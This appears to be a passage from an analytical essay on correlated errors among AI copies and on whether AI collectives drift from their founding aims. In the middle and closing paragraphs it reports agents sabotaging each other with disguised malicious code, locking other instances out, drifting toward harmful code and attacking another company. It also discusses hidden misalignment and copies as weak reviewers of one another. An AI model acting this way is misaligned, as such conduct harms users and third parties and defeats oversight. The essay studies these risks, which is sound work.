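| Correlation (*r*) | Variance with 10 copies | Variance with 1,000 copies | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
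| 0 | 0.10*s*² | 0.001*s*² | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.19*s*² | 0.10*s*² | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.55*s*² | 0.50*s*² | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.91*s*² | 0.90*s*² | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth two independent judges, and the next million copies would add almost nothing.

Errors in AI models' answers are often highly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports these correlations for rough numerical estimates on four sets of questions. Depending on the set, the correlation was between 0.73 and 0.91 for two answers from the same model, and between 0.37 and 0.60 for answers from different models. At these levels, a thousand answers from one model would be worth at most 1.4 independent answers, and one answer from each of a thousand different models would be worth between 1.7 and 2.7. The models were small, and a few questions with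 enormous answers probably inflated the correlations.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give an event a 50 percent chance will always be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, even if they have never shared a source. The correlations therefore reflect the uncertainty of the future as well as the models' shared misconceptions.

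Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. Using better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more when they were wrong, as did models from the same developer.

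Shared errors also make copies poor critics of one another. Suppose an instance gets 10 percent of its decisions wrong and another copy reviews them. If the reviewer independently misses 10 percent of those errors, only 1 percent of all decisions will be wrong and go unnoticed. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from something every copy misreads, at least 8 percent of all decisions will be wrong and go unnoticed, however many copies review the work.

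Correlation affects how agents act as well as what they estimate. Anthropic describes agents as "low variance", meaning they often do the same thing where people's actions would vary. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs all flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

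In a human bureaucracy, one office may start to cut corners while the next, under a stricter manager, does not, so the differences partly cancel out. If 1,000 AI copies all read the same ambiguous note, they may all cut the same corner on the same day. In the formula, raising the correlation between 1,000 members from 0 to 0.5 makes the variance of the group's average about 500 times larger, even though each member is as reliable as before. An AI collective might therefore be steadier than a human organization for long periods and then change more abruptly.

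These correlations depend on giving the copies similar questions and instructions. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three instances of one model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They sabotaged one another, sometimes with malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Almost all of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while runs with older models often ended with one instance locking the others out. A collective could therefore make its copies disagree by giving them opposing tasks. A copy told to find fault would probably not notice something that every copy misreads, but it could catch random mistakes, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

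One advantage of shared errors is that someone who finds a mistake in one copy has probably found it in all of them. A single correction to the copies' instructions may then fix it everywhere, whereas a human organization has to retrain its staff one by one.

### Does change have a direction?

None of this shows where a collective would drift. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal have proposed an alignment drift hypothesis, under which an AI system that changes would tend to move away from the aims its developers intended.

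Random changes to an AI system's dispositions would plausibly move it away from what its developers wanted. Suppose its conduct depends on 20 dispositions, each with two possible settings. Only one of the about one million combinations is exactly what the developers wanted. If the dispositions change at random, the system will almost certainly leave that combination and is very unlikely to return to it. Real aims leave more room for error, but the wrong combinations would still far outnumber the right ones.

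The same post raises the objection that hidden misalignment is a specific state too. An AI that secretly plans against its developers has to keep the same aim, conceal it, and coordinate with other instances that do the same. Random changes would disrupt these dispositions as well. On this view, random drift would more likely lead to inconsistent behavior than to a conspiracy. For example, one district might skip its checks while another does them twice. Such inconsistency could still do great harm in a system that ran the water supply.

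The objection is a good one, but both sides treat change as random, and the best-understood causes of drift are not random. Selection favors whatever gets copied most, such as units that skip a slow check. Fixed weights pull behavior back toward what a fresh instance would do. When Shao and colleagues' coding agent saved strategies from ordinary work, it became much more likely to write harmful code. In human organizations, the same cause can push in opposite directions in different settings. For example, the polio foundation broadened its aims after its success, while the temperance union became stricter after its defeat.

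The economist Robin Hanson pictures the history of values as something like a random walk, in which each generation moves a little and nothing pulls the next one back. Values then drift further from where they started, but slowly. After 100 equal steps, a random walk is typically about 10 steps from its starting point, compared with 100 for steady movement in one direction. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson allows that builders might keep an AI's values in a small protected part of the system. He thinks the values of such AIs taken together would still drift, because some AIs would gain influence and others would lose it. The same kind of selection changed the city's clinics in the earlier example.

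A ruling collective would only partly fit Hanson's picture. Its fixed weights would usually limit the random walk, but its units would still gain and lose influence within the collective.

Researchers could test whether the priorities of AI collectives drift in a consistent direction by starting 50 identical collectives with the same founding instructions, letting them work separately for many rounds, and measuring their priorities. Random changes would spread the collectives apart but leave their average near the starting point, while changes in a consistent direction would move the average. The result would hold only for that model and that kind of work. Still, it would be better evidence than sociologists can get, because they can't rerun the history of an organization like the German Social Democratic Party.

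### The missions that held

Research on human organizations also exaggerates how often they drift, because sociologists find little to explain in a charity that has done its job for 80 years. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 organizations drift from their missions, and that researchers write up one in ten of those but only one in a hundred of the rest. There will then be 20 studies of drift and 8 of missions that held, so 71 percent of the studies will describe drift even though only 20 percent of the organizations drifted.

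Researchers chose many of the best-known cases in this field because they were striking. Michels studied the party that seemed least likely to become an oligarchy, and the American printers' union became famous because it was an exception to his law. Such cases are good evidence of how a change can happen, step by step, but not of how often it happens.

Studies of large numbers of organizations or classrooms usually found less dramatic results. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in only a small share of Chicago's classrooms, and Mersland and Strøm found little sign of drift in the average microfinance lender. Shaw and Hill's study of wikis is a partial exception, but its clearest finding was about power, not aims.

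The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because some organizations that appear to have kept their missions may have drifted while their official statements stayed the same. An organization that writes its own history has little reason to look for such drift.

Evidence about AI systems is also skewed toward failures. OpenAI invited outside investigators after its agents had attacked another company, but people rarely publish long reports on agents that did what they were told. Most of the agents that took the hacking test that July were not part of the incident. We don't know how many of them found a message board and ignored it, and how many never found one.
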